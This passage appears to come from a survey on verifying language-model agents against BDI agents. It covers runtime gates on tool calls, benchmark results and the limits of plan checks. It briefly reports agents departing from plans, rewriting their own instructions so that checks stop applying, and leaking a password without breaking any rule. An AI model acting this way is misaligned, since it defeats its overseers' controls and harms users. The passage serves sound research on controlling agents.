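Blocking works so well here because the user requests every step and the agent only has to refrain from the wrong ones. A program that attempted every request would have scored 99% behind the same gate. On the airline benchmark that He and colleagues also used, a gate raised the larger model's success rate from 39% to 54% but did not help a smaller model that seldom broke the policy. On a third benchmark, the agent had to recognise from free text when something was due. The gate's decisions there were sometimes wrong, and enforcing them made the smaller model perform worse than it did with no help.

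### What carries over from BDI agents

A tool call is an action with preconditions and effects, so a program can check a sequence of calls in advance or test each one before it happens, as it can with a BDI agent's actions. The guarantees also depend on the same premises. Soteria's proofs require accurate tool contracts, just as the rover's plan check requires knowing how much charge it takes to cross a cell of sand. Most of Soteria's rules are prohibitions, so its results do not show how well it would maintain something that runs down, such as battery charge.

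A plan constrains a language model's behaviour much less than it constrains a Jason agent's. Jason's interpreter runs the plan in its library, so a proof about the plan is a proof about what the agent will attempt. A language model can depart from its plan. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the checklist given to the model marked a step as done, and the model generated a comment about this and then repeated the step.

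Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, identify three assumptions of ordinary program analysis that language-model agents break. The program may not stay fixed, because an agent can rewrite its own memory, instructions or code, and a check then applies only until the next revision. The basic facts in a rule may have no definite test. "The battery holds 20 units" is a comparison of numbers, whereas a cooking agent's "the food is rotten" may be another model's fallible opinion. (A BDI agent with a camera has this problem too, but its programmer can usually point to the beliefs it affects.)

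Finally, there may be no single correct record of what happened. Suppose a rule forbids acquiring a file twice without releasing it in between, and an agent that holds the file delegates the work to a second agent. One log may record the release before the second agent starts and another afterwards, so the same run would obey the rule in the first log but break it in the second. A BDI interpreter's record is less open to interpretation because the interpreter creates most of its events itself, as it adds goals and beliefs.

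A BDI agent is also limited to the actions in its plans, while a language-model agent may do something that no rule covers. Barke and Murali give the example of an agent that reads an email, leaks a password and then replies, without breaking a rule that it must read before replying. They suggest forbidding everything except a list of permitted actions. Soteria's strict mode takes this approach, letting the model make only the calls that a fully verified plan allows at that point. The restriction also blocks harmless requests. If a customer who is cancelling one reservation asks about another, the agent cannot look it up until the plan has a step for it.
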